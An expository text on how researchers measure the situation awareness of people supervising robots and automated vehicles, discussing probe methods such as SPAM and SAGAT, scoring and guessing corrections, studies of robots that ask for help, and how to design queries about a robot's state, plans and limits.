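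Miles and colleagues also describe a study by Morgan and others that tested part of the reasoning behind SPAM. If people keep the most important facts in their heads and leave the rest on the display, they should answer queries about important facts faster. As predicted, people answered general queries faster than specific ones, but they answered high-priority queries no faster than low-priority ones. Response times may therefore depend less on what people choose to remember than the theory suggests.

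Caution can even reverse the ranking of two operators. Suppose Maya and Omar each answer 20 two-choice queries. Maya answers quickly and guesses when unsure, while Omar checks the screen first.

| | Maya | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 12 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Average time for correct answers | 3 seconds | 5 seconds |

Maya's correct answers were faster on average, but most of them could be lucky guesses. Someone who finds the answers to 4 queries and guesses the other 16 can expect to get half of the guesses right, for a total of 4 + 8 = 12 correct answers. If Maya spent 6 seconds finding each answer and 1.5 seconds on each guess, the average for the 12 correct answers would be (4 × 6 + 8 × 1.5) ÷ 12 = 3 seconds. In that case, Maya took a second longer than Omar to find an answer.

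Speed is easiest to interpret when everyone's accuracy is high, as it was in the chess study. The radar students answered only 71% of queries correctly. Miles and colleagues left out the times for wrong answers and for correct answers that took more than 40 seconds. This is standard practice, but it loses data, and it means that people who get the hard queries wrong are timed mostly on the easy ones. The main analysis covered only 39 of the 71 students because the other 32 had no usable time for at least one type of query. They had either never been asked a query of that type or had answered it wrongly.

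The acceptance step removes some of the effect of workload, but a robot can still stop just after the supervisor accepts and delay the answer. A supervisor who sees the prompt can look over all three robots before accepting it. The supervisor then seems busier and answers faster, although neither workload nor situation awareness has changed.

A slow acceptance also doesn't always mean a heavy workload. Durso and colleagues had planted errors in an earlier run, such as a pilot repeating an instruction incorrectly. The controllers who later took longest to pick up the phone had caught more of these errors. Durso and colleagues suggest that these controllers were reluctant to take their attention off the traffic. The finding is tentative because there were only 12 controllers, but it is a reason to also measure workload another way.

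### Spoken queries and messages from a commander

Researchers can also ask questions during a task without following the whole SPAM procedure. Jones and Endsley (2004), in *Use of Real-Time Probes for Measuring Situation Awareness*, asked operators questions aloud while they worked and recorded the accuracy and speed of their answers. Both measures had a weak but statistically significant correlation with SAGAT scores. They also correlated with workload, so an operator could score low because they were busy or because they were unaware of the situation.

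Scoring only accuracy is simpler because it doesn't require a precise timer. But with the displays in view, people who have enough time will get nearly everything right. Accuracy is informative when answering takes some understanding, or when people are too busy to look everything up. In the second case, the score again depends partly on workload.

Researchers can also disguise a query as part of the job. Cummings's *The Need for Command and Control Instant Message Adaptive Interfaces* describes an experiment in which 42 US Navy participants supervised simulated Tomahawk missiles that they could redirect to new targets in flight. Naval ships already used instant messaging, so the queries arrived as chat messages that seemed to come from a superior. One query was how many missiles would have hit their targets by a certain time, and another was which missile could reach a particular target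 soonest.

Cummings used the correctness of the answer to measure awareness and the response time to measure workload. In SPAM, part of that time would have counted as evidence of awareness. People don't accept a chat message as a separate step before answering it, so the researcher can't separate the time they spent finishing other work from the time they spent finding the answer. To get both measures, a researcher could have the "commander" first ask whether the supervisor is free to talk.

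Queries disguised as chat messages from a superior are realistic but hard to ignore. Many participants answered the chat before dealing with missiles that urgently needed new targets, although the instructions ranked chat as the least important task. The awareness scores did not differ significantly between levels of workload. Cummings suggests that the queries or their timing may not have been sensitive enough, or that the chat itself may have reduced some participants' awareness.

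### Questioning supervisors of uncrewed vehicles

Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser (2009), in *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*, questioned people while they supervised two simulated military vehicles, an aircraft and a ground vehicle. During each five-minute mission, participants had six seconds to identify each target the aircraft found. They also gave the ground vehicle instructions whenever it stopped, pressed a key if they saw an icon move on the map, and watched a message channel for their own call sign.

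In each mission, participants received four yes-or-no queries over the same channel, such as whether the ground vehicle had needed a new route or whether there were enemy troops in a certain sector. The queries covered perception and comprehension but not projection. The mission continued while participants answered, and the researchers scored the answers only for accuracy.

In the first experiment, 16 participants did all the work without automation. They averaged 2.67 correct answers out of 4, or 67%, and making the other tasks harder had no significant effect on this score.

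The second experiment, with another 16 participants, tested software that took over target identification halfway through a mission. Each participant completed 12 missions. The software never came on in four missions, always came on in another four, and in the remaining four came on only if the participant had noticed fewer than half of the icon movements up to that point. The researchers call this last condition adaptive automation. Scores differed significantly between conditions in the second half of the missions but not in the first.

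| Condition | Queries answered correctly in the second half |
|---|---|
| No automation | 29.7% |
| Automation always came on | 58.2% |
| Adaptive automation | 65.6% |

Both kinds of automation led to significantly better scores than no automation, but the difference between the two was not significant. Only two queries fell in the second half of each mission, so each participant had eight chances to answer in each condition. Parasuraman and colleagues acknowledge that having so few queries may have made the measure too insensitive to distinguish between the two kinds of automation.

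The score without automation is surprisingly low. Guessing yes or no would give a score of about 50%, and participants in the first experiment had scored 67% on very similar missions. Perhaps busy participants left many queries unanswered and the researchers counted these as wrong. The paper does not report how they scored missing answers.

That explanation could account for nearly the whole effect. If participants were right 67% of the time whenever they answered, with or without automation, a score of 29.7% would mean they answered about 44% of the queries (29.7 ÷ 67), and a score of 65.6% would mean they answered about 98%. Automation would then have given them time to reply without making them more aware of the situation.

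Participants in the experiment also acknowledged their call sign more often with automation, which suggests that they had more time for messages of every kind. They noticed 23% of the icon movements without automation, 43% when it always came on and 58% when it was adaptive. This is some evidence that their awareness improved, though they may also have had more time to press the key. Separate counts of wrong and missing answers would have made the query scores much easier to interpret.

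### When to keep the robots running

Real-time probes are most useful when stopping the robots would be dangerous, impractical or unrealistic. Nobody has to land a drone, hold a van in place or keep a walking robot balanced while the supervisor answers. *Physiological measurement of situation awareness* (Festa, Kim and colleagues, 2025), which Endsley co-authored, describes the need to freeze a simulation as a limit on using SAGAT in the real world.

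A query can still be a dangerous distraction during a live operation. Green and colleagues warn against interrupting real missions and note that researchers commonly use SPAM in simulators too. In a field trial, the supervisor should at least be free to ignore a prompt, and the prompt should not cover the map or sound like a robot's alarm. Even in a simulator, performance declined when Pierce, Strybel and Vu (2008) asked questions during the task (*Comparing Situation Awareness Measurement Techniques in a Low Fidelity Air Traffic Control*).

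Letting supervisors postpone queries makes the method safer, but their answers will come mostly from calm periods. If a robot falls down the stairs and the supervisor ignores prompts for the next three minutes, the study will have no answers from those minutes, when awareness mattered most. Researchers should record every prompt that the supervisor did not accept, along with what the robots were doing at the time. If supervisors accept 90% of prompts with one display and 60% with another, the two sets of answers come from different samples of the work.

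Real-time probes also produce fewer answers. The radar students got 8 to 12 awareness queries in a run of 40 to 50 minutes, and a single freeze can include that many. Freezing is therefore a quicker way to cover many topics when a good simulator is available and the supervisor can stop work without harm. It is also better for finding out what a supervisor would still know if the screen failed.

For live military trials, Green and colleagues propose using questions that commanders already ask. Soldiers routinely report on a list of facts that their commanders consider essential. Testers could compare these reports with what was true and calculate what share of the known facts a unit reported, how many of its reports were correct, and how long the reports took. Green and colleagues stress that nobody has yet validated this as a measure of awareness.

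A similar approach could work for search robots. A mission leader might ask the supervisor every ten minutes which areas the robots have finished searching and which robots are out of contact, and researchers could check the replies against the robots' logs. The supervisor would have to answer these questions anyway, so the test would add little work. But the leader would choose the questions to suit the mission, so two supervisors might get questions of very different difficulty.

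## Single questions and time limits in short studies

Answering a full set of queries takes a participant a lot of time. In *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (2025), 31 people worked with a group of robots through a tablet and answered 28 SAGAT queries, 14 in each of two pauses. The study took each participant up to two hours, including the training video and questionnaires.

Many robot experiments now run online, with participants who are paid for a few minutes' work. Fourteen queries in a row would take up much of such a session. Researchers can save time by drawing a few queries from a longer list. *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (2022) did this with multiple-choice queries about a robot that gathered wood and stone, because covering everything a participant might know would have required a very large number of queries.

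Other researchers repeat a single question. It takes a few seconds, so they can ask it often. But it covers only one fact, and after the first time participants know to watch for it. Only each participant's first answer is unaffected by this knowledge, so it is worth analysing separately.

Online participants can also consult notes or a phone without the researcher seeing, which is one reason to limit the time for answering.

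### What a time limit changes

Researchers can limit how long people watch, how long they have to answer, or both. In *Take over!*, Lu, Happee and de Winter (2020) showed 32 people animated clips of 1 to 20 seconds, filmed from the driver's seat of an automated car. After each clip, participants had 5 seconds to choose between braking, swerving left, swerving right and doing nothing, and 10 seconds to rate the danger. They then rebuilt the scene from memory by placing cars on a top-down view of the road.

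In an earlier study with a similar rebuilding task, Lu and others found that people needed to watch for about 7 seconds to know how many cars there were and where, and up to 20 seconds to know the cars' relative speeds as well. If people were asked about speed after a 7-second clip, many of their answers would therefore be guesses.

Short clips suit questions about catching up, such as how quickly a supervisor can grasp the position of a robot they have been ignoring. They are less useful for testing whether a supervisor keeps track of several robots for an hour. They do leave little time for rehearsal, the silent repetition of a fact to keep it in memory.

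A limit on answering time makes it harder to consult notes. It also cuts short attempts to work out the answer from half-remembered facts, which is only partly desirable because such reasoning is part of comprehension and projection.

The time limit also makes the score depend partly on reading speed. Consider the query "If nobody steps in, which robot will be the first to run low on charge?" With three robots listed as answers, the participant has 21 words to read. Suppose Ines, from the previous section, reads four words a second and Tom reads two and a half. Ines finishes reading after about 5 seconds and Tom after more than 8. With a limit of 8 seconds, Tom fails however well he knows the state of the batteries. A researcher can choose a fairer limit by first timing people on queries of the same length that require no knowledge of the robots.

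Some people will still run out of time, and the researcher needs a rule for scoring the queries they leave unanswered. Suppose a study asks participants 100 three-choice queries with each of two displays. With the old display, they answer 90 queries and get 54 right. With the new one, they answer 70 and get 49 right.

| Rule for missing answers | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as wrong | 54% | 49% |
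| Leave them out | 60% | 70% |
| Give each one a third of a point, as for a guess | 57% | 59% |

The old display does better under the first rule and clearly worse under the second. Which rule is fair depends on why people ran out of time. Someone who was still trying to remember the answer probably didn't know it, while someone who was still reading may have known it. It is best to choose the rule before seeing any data.

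### A robot that asks for help it doesn't need

Roy, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *I Need Your Help... or Do I?*, used a single repeated question to test a way of keeping supervisors aware of what a robot is doing. In this method, which they call performative autonomy, a robot that could act alone asks for advice anyway, so that the person has to think about its actions.

In the first experiment, 264 online participants spent eight minutes watching a simulated Astrobee, a free-flying robot used on the International Space Station, as it moved cargo. The video looked live but consisted of clips recorded in advance. Every 80 seconds, the robot came to a blocked berth, one of three places where it could put cargo. What happened next depended on the participant's group:

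- The silent robot solved the problem without a word.
- A second robot proposed a solution and asked for a yes or no. If the person said no, it asked which option they preferred.
- A third robot made no proposal and asked the person to choose between possible solutions.

Participants also had a second task, in another window, that made it hard to keep watching the robot. They saw a series of numbers and, depending on the version of the task, had to type the current number, the one before it, or the one before that. These three versions produced light, medium and heavy workloads. Every 50 seconds, participants rated their workload from 1 to 5.

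To measure awareness, the software hid the screen every 100 seconds and asked which of the three berths was currently blocked. Each freeze probe had one level 1 query, and an eight-minute run had room for only four probes.

Participants answered correctly 62% of the time if the robot had asked them to choose, 60% if it had asked yes-or-no questions, and 44% if it had stayed silent. Roy and colleagues report Bayes factors, which divide the probability of the data if there is a difference by their probability if there is none. The Bayes factor was about 12,000 for the choice questions against silence and 772 for the yes-or-no questions against silence. The robot's questions did not raise participants' ratings of their workload, although a harder number task did.

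That is strong evidence of a difference between groups, but the measure would be almost useless for comparing individuals. If everyone in a group had the same 60% chance of answering each query correctly, luck alone would give their four-query scores a standard deviation of about 0.24. The standard deviations in the three groups were between 0.24 and 0.26, so a participant who scored four out of four may have been no more aware than one who scored two.

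The second experiment, with 318 new participants, used a robot that made mistakes. It sometimes misjudged which berth was blocked, and in at least three of its five placements it was wrong about where the cargo should go instead. This time awareness did not differ overall between the three robots. The Bayes factor was 0.09, so the data were about 11 times as probable without a difference as with one.

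The robot's behaviour mattered under light and heavy workloads. Under a light workload, participants scored 59% with the silent robot, 53% with choice questions and 34% with yes-or-no questions. Under a heavy workload, participants scored 57% with choice questions and 38% in each of the other two groups. Under a medium workload, the evidence was against any difference.

Roy and colleagues used short measures of awareness and workload so that they could question people repeatedly without distracting them too much. They describe these measures as a key limitation and suggest adding more robust ones, such as SAGAT, that are used less often.

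### Correcting for guesses

A participant who never looked at the robot would still pick the blocked berth about one time in three, so a score of 44% is less impressive than it sounds. A standard correction assumes that people either know the answer or guess blindly. If a share *k* of the answers come from knowledge, and guesses succeed with probability *c*, the expected share of correct answers is

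*p* = *k* + (1 − *k*) × *c*

Solving for *k* gives

*k* = (*p* − *c*) / (1 − *c*)

For the silent robot in the first experiment, *p* is 0.44 and *c* is 1/3, so *k* is about 0.16. Out of 100 answers, participants would know 16 and guess the other 84. A third of the guesses, 28, would be right, which makes 44 correct answers in all.

| Experiment and workload | Robot's behaviour | Correct answers | Corrected for guessing |
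|---|---|---|---|
| 1, all workloads | Choice questions | 0.62 | 0.43 |
| 1, all workloads | Yes-or-no questions | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| 1, all workloads | Silent | 0.44 | 0.16 |
| 2, light | Choice questions | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| 2, light | Yes-or-no questions | 0.34 | 0.01 |
| 2, light | Silent | 0.59 | 0.39 |
| 2, heavy | Choice questions | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| 2, heavy | Yes-or-no questions | 0.38 | 0.07 |
| 2, heavy | Silent | 0.38 | 0.07 |

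(The corrected figures for the first experiment use averages with three decimal places.)

In the first experiment, participants whose robot asked them to choose scored 1.4 times as high as those with the silent robot before the correction, and nearly three times as high after it. The larger ratio is not stronger statistical evidence of a difference, because the formula rescales every group's scores in the same way.

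The corrected figures also suggest that even the best group knew less than half of the time which berth was blocked. In the second experiment, participants who had a light workload and answered yes-or-no questions did no better than if they had never seen the video.

The formula can mislead when its assumptions fail. Someone who can rule out one berth will guess correctly half of the time, and the formula counts part of that success as full knowledge. If one berth is blocked more often than the others, a person who always picks it will be right more than a third of the time. If the researcher counts missing answers as wrong, a participant who lets the time run out scores zero, while one who knows just as little but clicks at random scores a third on average.

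A group can score at chance level without guessing. If a third of the people know the answer and the rest are confidently wrong, the group will also score 33%. This matters in the second experiment, where the robot could give people a false idea of which berth was blocked.

### Did the robot give away the answer?

The awareness query and the robot's questions were both about the blocked berth. The paper's text does not quote the robot's questions, but they could have revealed the answer. If a robot with three berths asks whether to use berth 1 or berth 3, berth 2 must be blocked. If it proposes berth 1 and asks for a yes or no, the person can at least rule out berth 1. The silent robot offered such hints only through its movements.

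Fairly modest hints would have been enough to produce the whole effect in the first experiment. If participants remembered the answer from the robot's choice question in 32 of 100 cases, and otherwise did as well as those with the silent robot, they would get 32 + 68 × 0.44 ≈ 62 right, which matches the actual result. For the yes-or-no questions, if participants knew no more than the silent robot's group but could always rule out one berth, they would know 16 answers in 100 and guess half of the other 84 correctly, for a total of 58. The actual figure was 60.

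A person who learns from the robot which berth is blocked has still gained level 1 awareness. But a gain made this way would undermine Roy and colleagues' explanation, which is that questions prompt deeper reflection than status updates do. If people simply remembered what the robot had told them, a statement such as "Berth 2 is blocked, so I am using berth 3" might work just as well without requiring a reply. Roy and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare questions with statements. A query about perception also could not show whether people had reflected on anything.

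The second experiment is a partial test, because the robot's hints were sometimes false. If each of the robot's mistakes named the wrong berth as blocked, a participant who accepted every yes-or-no proposal would have been right at most 40% of the time. Participants who were asked yes-or-no questions scored 34% under a light workload and 38% under a heavy one, which is consistent with accepting every proposal. But participants with the silent robot, which gave no false hints, also scored 38% under a heavy workload. The comparison under a light workload is more informative, because the silent robot's group scored 59% there.

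Hints in the robot's wording explain the results for the yes-or-no questions better than those for the choice questions. Roy and colleagues write that the choice questions would not have exposed the flaws in the robot's perception, which suggests that they did not reveal which berth the robot had classified as blocked. That would explain why people did well with them even when the robot was wrong, but such questions could not have revealed the right answer in the first experiment either. Perhaps people looked at the berths to reply and remembered what they saw, which is much closer to what Roy and colleagues had in mind.

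Roy and colleagues explain the poor yes-or-no results differently. To reply to a proposal, a person has to work out the best option, compare it with the robot's and, if they differ, reject the proposal and choose again. They may also stop to consider whether the robot is to blame for a mistake. Participants took an average of 15.9 seconds to answer yes-or-no questions and 8.7 seconds to answer choice questions. Their responses led to the best action 54% of the time with yes-or-no questions and 78% with choice questions.

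The data are public, so someone could test these explanations by sorting the awareness answers according to whether the robot's latest proposal had been correct. If false hints caused the low scores, participants should have done well after correct proposals and badly after incorrect ones, and their wrong answers should have clustered on the berth the robot had wrongly judged blocked. If the extra effort caused the low scores, the wrong answers should have been spread more evenly across the berths.

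The timing of the queries could also help show whether people were relying on their memory of what the robot had said. If the robot's 80-second cycle of questions and the 100-second cycle of awareness queries started together, the first three queries came 20, 40 and 60 seconds after the robot's latest question. People relying on memory should have done worse as the gap grew.

Before a new study starts, the researcher could check whether the robot's messages hint at the answer by showing them, without the video, to a few people and asking which berth is blocked. If they are right more often than the one in three expected by chance, the messages reveal part of the answer. A second query that the messages can't help with, such as where the robot is now, would show whether people had become more aware of anything else. A further group whose robot only makes statements would separate the effect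 of being asked questions from that of receiving information.

### Later studies of the same idea

Several follow-up studies used a game in which a robot collects resources of four colours and a person spends them to clear stations on a grid. The first, *Worth the Wait* (Sousa Silva, Lieng and colleagues, 2023), found that people took longer to finish when the robot asked questions but rated it a better teammate. The study did not measure situation awareness.

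Roy and Williams (2024) also used a resource game, with 404 participants and a robot that periodically spoke to them in ways meant to raise their awareness. The study did not demonstrate any effect of the strategy, which Roy and Williams attribute to the experimental set-up.

In *Collabor-Action!*, Bezerra, Smith and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments, each with 120 people, to develop and test a robot that adjusts how much it consults a person according to that person's awareness and workload. Participants played an online version of the game while doing a number-memory task, and answered awareness questions. They found strong evidence that workload affected awareness (Bayes factor 27.6). The researchers concluded that letting people choose how much the robot consults them may work better than having it adapt by itself.

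Sousa Silva, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robotic Performative Autonomy in Collaborative Contexts Impacted by Latency*, recruited 115 people to play three games each in a laboratory. They analysed data from 76, having excluded most of the others for failing attention checks. From time to time, the software hid the resource amounts and asked which colour was highest. As with the query about the berths, participants could answer only from memory, but here they had to compare four amounts, and the researchers treated the question as a test of comprehension.

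Participants answered correctly about 88% of the time, whether the robot asked them to choose (87.6%), asked for a yes or no (88.8%) or announced its decision (87.2%). Communication delays of up to 30 seconds made no difference either. Correcting for guessing among four colours lowers the overall score to 84%, which still left little room for any robot to improve on the others. The Bayes factors gave strong evidence against an effect on these scores, but the question was easy, so they can't rule out a difference in awareness that a harder question would have detected.

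Sousa Silva and colleagues suggest two reasons for the high scores. The robot spoke every 50 seconds, more often than in the space-station study, and participants could always see everything they needed, whereas those in the earlier study had to switch between two windows.

The two studies also made different comparisons. In the space-station study, the large gap in scores was between robots that asked questions and one that stayed silent, and the two kinds of question led to almost the same score. All three robots in the 2025 study spoke, so its results are compatible with the earlier finding that questions worked better than silence, but they give no sign that questions work better than statements.

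Participants may also have learned over three games to watch the highest colour because they knew the question would come. Sousa Silva and colleagues recommend giving each person only one game in future, and varying the questions so that people can't predict their content or timing.

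## Choosing what to ask the supervisor of a robot

Every awareness query in the space-station study was about the cargo berths. In the second experiment the robot sometimes misjudged which berth was blocked, but no query covered which berth the robot had marked as blocked. Someone who knew that berth 2 was blocked, but not that the robot had marked berth 1 instead, would have scored full marks and then been confused by the robot's next move.

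When a robot chooses its own actions, the queries need to cover several subjects beyond the usual ones. The supervisor may need to know the robot's health, position, current action and plan, the reasons for that plan, the uncertainty in its software's outputs, and what it can't do. With several robots, the supervisor must also know which one needs attention. A goal-directed task analysis should identify these needs, as long as the analyst asks about the robots as well as their job.

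### Knowing the world and knowing the robot

Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, offer a good way to sort these needs. Their model, written for the US Army Research Laboratory, describes what an interface should tell a person about an agent, meaning a robot or program that acts with some independence. It has three levels:

- SAT 1 covers the agent's current state, goals, intentions and proposed actions.
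- SAT 2 covers the reasoning behind those actions and the constraints that the agent takes into account.
- SAT 3 covers the agent's predictions, including the chance of success and how uncertain the predictions are.

This model's numbering follows Endsley's three levels, but it describes the information an interface gives about one agent, whereas Endsley's model describes a person's knowledge of the whole situation. Its levels also don't have to build on each other the way Endsley's do. Chen and colleagues point out that a supervisor in a hurry may need only the agent's proposed action and its likely outcome. A supervisor who can't explain a robot's reasoning may therefore still know enough to decide whether to step in.

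To test a supervisor, a researcher has to turn this list of information into queries. Suppose the van from the earlier example is blocking Robot C again.

| Level of awareness | Query about the surroundings | Query about the robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What is in front of Robot C? (A van) | What is Robot C doing? (Waiting for the path to clear) |
| 2 | Why is the van there? (The driver is unloading furniture) | Why doesn't Robot C go round it? (Its map marks the road as off limits) |
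| 3 | Will the van still be there in five minutes? (Yes) | What will Robot C do if it is? (Turn back and try another street) |

A supervisor who can answer only the questions about the surroundings may steer the robot around the van by hand, although it was about to find another route by itself. If the supervisor can answer only the questions about the robot, they can't tell whether it will need another route.

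The two sets of queries also need different ground truth. A camera can show whether a van is there, but only the robot's log shows what its software has detected. If the software mistakes a plastic bag for a rock, the answer to "Is there a solid obstacle in front of Robot C?" is no, but the answer to "Has Robot C detected a solid obstacle?" is yes. A supervisor needs both answers to understand why the robot has stopped on a clear path. If the query were just "Is there an obstacle?", participants would have to guess which of the two questions the researcher meant.

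Moments when the robot is wrong are especially useful for testing. Chen and colleagues want people's trust to match the robot's reliability, so that they accept its decisions when it is right and override them when it is wrong. They do not expect better information to make people trust a robot more. Suppose the delivery robots need no help at 90% of randomly chosen moments. A supervisor who stops paying attention and always answers "no" to "Does any robot need help?" will score 90%. To tell that person from an attentive one, the researcher needs enough freezes at which the correct answer is yes.

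*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) describes an experiment by Selkowitz and others that included queries about a robot's reasoning. Participants watched a simulated environment for threats while keeping track of a robot that carried supplies for a squad of soldiers. Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015) had studied the same robot in *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*. Each participant used four versions of the robot's display. The simplest showed SAT 1 information, such as the robot's location, resources and current goal. The next added the main reason for its actions, such as saving time. A third added predictions of its arrival time and resource use, and the fullest also showed how uncertain the information was.

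The researchers used SAGAT-style queries. Unsurprisingly, participants were better at predicting what the robot would do when the display included predictions. They also understood the robot's reasons better when the display included predictions than when it showed the reasons alone. Perhaps it is easier to see why a robot is saving power when the screen also shows how little it will have left. The effects were modest, with the display accounting for about 6% of the variation in scores. Level 1 scores did not differ between displays.

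Marking uncertainty brought no further gain, and the paper concludes that this detail was not necessary for awareness in that task. But queries about a robot's reasons and future state can miss what people learn about its uncertainty. Someone might answer "It will arrive in ten minutes" with either display, but they would know that the estimate could be badly wrong only with the display that marks uncertainty. A study of an uncertainty display therefore needs at least one query about uncertainty.

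### Queries about health, plans, reasons and limits

Here is a possible list for the company with three delivery robots.

| Subject | Query | Source of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Health | Which robot, if any, has a fault that is slowing it down? | Fault log and an inspection after the run |
| Position | Where is Robot B? (mark the map) | A tracking system separate from the robot's own |
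| Current action | Is Robot C driving, planning, waiting or broken down? | State recorded by its software |
| Plan | Which street will Robot B take next? | Route stored at the moment of the freeze |
| Reasons | Why did Robot A turn back? | The rule that triggered the change of route |
| Uncertainty | Which robot is least certain of its own position? | Error estimates in the logs |
| Limits | Is any robot heading for something it can't cross without help? | Planned routes, compared with earlier driving tests |
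| Need for attention | Which robot, if any, should get help first? | A rule that the researcher sets before the study |

People who work with robots have made mistakes about most of these subjects. Senaratne, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Dynamic Situational Awareness in Human Robot Teams*, interviewed 16 people with repeated experience of robots in search and rescue, farming, mining, manufacturing, surgery and craft work. One, who worked alongside a robot that made aircraft parts, said people had disrupted the work because they thought the robot was broken when it was standing still to plan. Members of a search team described taking control of a robot that was climbing a rocky slope slowly. They had found it hard to judge the ground from the screen, so they did not see that the robot had good reason to be slow. They forced it upwards, and it rolled over and broke the drone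 on its back.

Queries about reasons are the hardest to mark. An interviewee who worked with an apple-picking robot was puzzled when its arm took a strange path. The software had calculated eight paths and picked one at random. "Why did the arm go that way?" would be a poor query, because the true answer contains no information about the orchard and would not help anyone supervise the robot. When a trained neural network chooses a robot's actions, the log may not contain a reason. In both cases it is safer to ask about something the supervisor can act on, such as whether the arm will clear the next branch.

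A similar problem arises when the log records a probability, because that number is itself an estimate. If a robot's software calculates a 95% chance that the robot will climb a kerb, but such robots succeed only half of the time, a supervisor who answers "95%" has read the screen correctly but greatly overestimated the robot's chance of success. The researcher could ask separately what chance the software has calculated and whether the robot is likely to succeed. The second answer matters more for deciding whether to step in.

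Some facts about a robot's limits, such as the highest kerb that a delivery robot can climb, don't change during a run. A query about them during the run would test the supervisor's training rather than awareness of the situation, so it is better to ask about them beforehand. Senaratne, Attfield and colleagues (2026), in *HRI-SA*, did this in an experiment with simulated search robots. After a tutorial, participants answered questions about their instructions, and the experimenter explained anything they had got wrong. During the run, it is more useful to ask whether a robot is approaching a kerb that is too high for it. If a participant answers wrongly after passing the test on kerb heights, lack of training is a less likely explanation.

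A query that asks which robot should get help first needs a rule for ranking the robots. Robot A may be slightly late with a hot meal while Robot B is blocking a wheelchair ramp. A company could decide that danger to people always comes first, followed by the longest delay. Participants need to know this rule before the run, or the query will test whether they share the researcher's priorities. The choices should also include "none of them", because otherwise participants can infer from the query that some robot is in trouble.

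Some displays nearly answer the query "Which vehicle is most likely to need help?" Bogg and Birrell's *How a Visual Alert Reduced Unnecessary Human Intervention in an Automated Vehicle* describes one for remote operators of several automated vehicles. It gave a figure for how likely each vehicle was to need help, started a timer when a vehicle stopped, and alerted the operator after the vehicle had been stationary for ten seconds. An operator could answer the query by finding the highest figure, whereas an operator with a plain map would have to understand the situation. If operators with the display score higher than those with the map, the researcher has learned that the figures were easy to remember. Finding out whether operators understood the problem takes a further query, such as why the vehicle has stopped.

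### Testing the supervisor of a driverless vehicle

Scholtz, whose list of roles separates supervisors from operators and bystanders, also led an early attempt to write queries for a robot's supervisor. *Evaluation of a Human-Robot Interface* (Scholtz, Antonishek and Young, 2004), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sets out a way to judge interfaces for robotic vehicles by how well they keep a supervisor aware of the situation.

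A hypothetical study illustrates what can go wrong with queries for robot supervisors. Ten people each watch ten scenarios involving a driverless vehicle. After each scenario, they answer the same three level 1 queries, pick out the risks from a list of 12, and answer one level 3 query written for that scenario, with "I don't know" among the choices.

This design combines level 1 queries that are repeated in every scenario with level 3 queries that change between scenarios. Each level 1 query gets 100 answers, and its wording never changes, so a researcher can compare scenarios. But as with any repeated question, participants soon know what to look out for. They can't prepare for the level 3 queries like this, but each of those gets only ten answers, so one person's answer moves the result by 10 percentage points. If people do worse in one scenario than in another, the level 3 query may simply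 have been harder.

The level 1 queries may also be too easy. Suppose ten people have a mean score of 2.5 out of 3 in a scenario. They have given 25 correct answers out of 30, so even a perfect interface could add only five more. With such a ceiling effect, the interface may make the basic facts so clear that it needs no improvement, or participants may have learned to watch for the three queried facts at the expense of others. Changing the level 1 queries between scenarios would help to separate these explanations.

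Careless wording in the list of risks can also lower scores. Suppose a researcher writes "pedestrian right-ahead" to mean a pedestrian either on the right or ahead. Many people will take it to mean straight in front. If a pedestrian is standing on the right, and six of the ten participants leave the box empty for this reason, the score for that risk is 40%, although all ten saw the pedestrian. Separate entries for "on the right" and "in front" would prevent this.

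A list also reminds people of risks they had not considered. Someone who never thought about pedestrians may see the word and decide there must have been some. It helps to include plausible risks that were absent from the scene and count how often participants tick them, much as Collier and Follesø count false alarms.

A level 3 query can have two answers that experienced drivers could defend. Suppose participants have to say what the vehicle should do when there is debris in another lane. It could carry on because its own lane is clear, or slow down because a car in the other lane may swerve to avoid the debris.

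"What should the vehicle do?" calls for a judgement about driving, whereas "What will the vehicle do?" is about its software and has a definite answer even if the software drives badly. But participants can answer the second question only if the display shows the vehicle's plan or they have learned how it behaves. Otherwise they will probably say what they would do themselves, and the score will measure how closely the vehicle's driving resembles theirs. A researcher can find many of the queries that lack a single clear answer in advance by giving them to a few experts who can see the whole scene and all the data. If the experts disagree, the researcher needs to reword the query or accept more than one answer as correct.

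Offering "I don't know" as an answer departs from Endsley's advice to have people guess. People who choose it will score lower than people who know just as little but guess. But the option shows when people are aware that they don't know, which a guess would hide. A supervisor who knows they have lost track of a robot will probably look at it again, while one who is confidently wrong has no reason to. For level 3 queries, "I don't know" can even be the best answer if nothing on the display would let anyone predict what comes next. Researchers who offer the option should report both how often people chose it and how often they answered wrongly.

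In *Implementation of a situation awareness assessment tool for evaluation of human-robot interfaces*, Scholtz, Antonishek and Young (2005) wrote scenarios and SAGAT queries for people who supervise a driverless vehicle on the road, and refined their method through two experiments. In a third experiment, they used their own graphical interface to test the refined method's sensitivity, which is its ability to show a difference in awareness when one exists.

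It makes sense to refine the queries before testing their sensitivity, because faults like those in the invented study can hide a real difference between interfaces. Two interfaces may get the same score because supervisors are equally aware with both, or because the queries can't detect the difference. A researcher can check the queries by first testing them on a difference that ought to be obvious. With the delivery robots, the researcher could remove the planned routes from one version of the display and ask which street each robot will take next. If supervisors do no worse without the routes, the query is probably too easy to guess, and an equal score for two more similar displays would be weak evidence that supervisors are equally aware with both.

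### What a supervisor needs to know keeps changing

In the invented study of a driverless vehicle, the three level 1 queries stay the same whatever happens on the road. That is fair only if the three facts are always worth knowing. Senaratne and colleagues argue that researchers have too often assumed that the best awareness means knowing everything all the time. They distinguish required awareness, what a person needs to know at a given moment for the team to do well, from actual awareness, what the person knows. They draw required awareness as a band rather than a line because learning a fact slightly early or late often does no harm.

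All 16 interviewees agreed that the awareness a supervisor needs varies during a mission. Fourteen linked it to how critical or difficult the task was. The need rose when robots entered unfamiliar places or met changes their software could not handle, and fell in simple, known surroundings. Eight said it grew with the number of robots per person. Five said it fell as a mission went on, because by then they knew what to expect. Supervisors usually needed less awareness with more capable robots, except when the robot could decide for itself to switch between manual and automatic control. They then had to notice each switch and judge whether it was a good idea.

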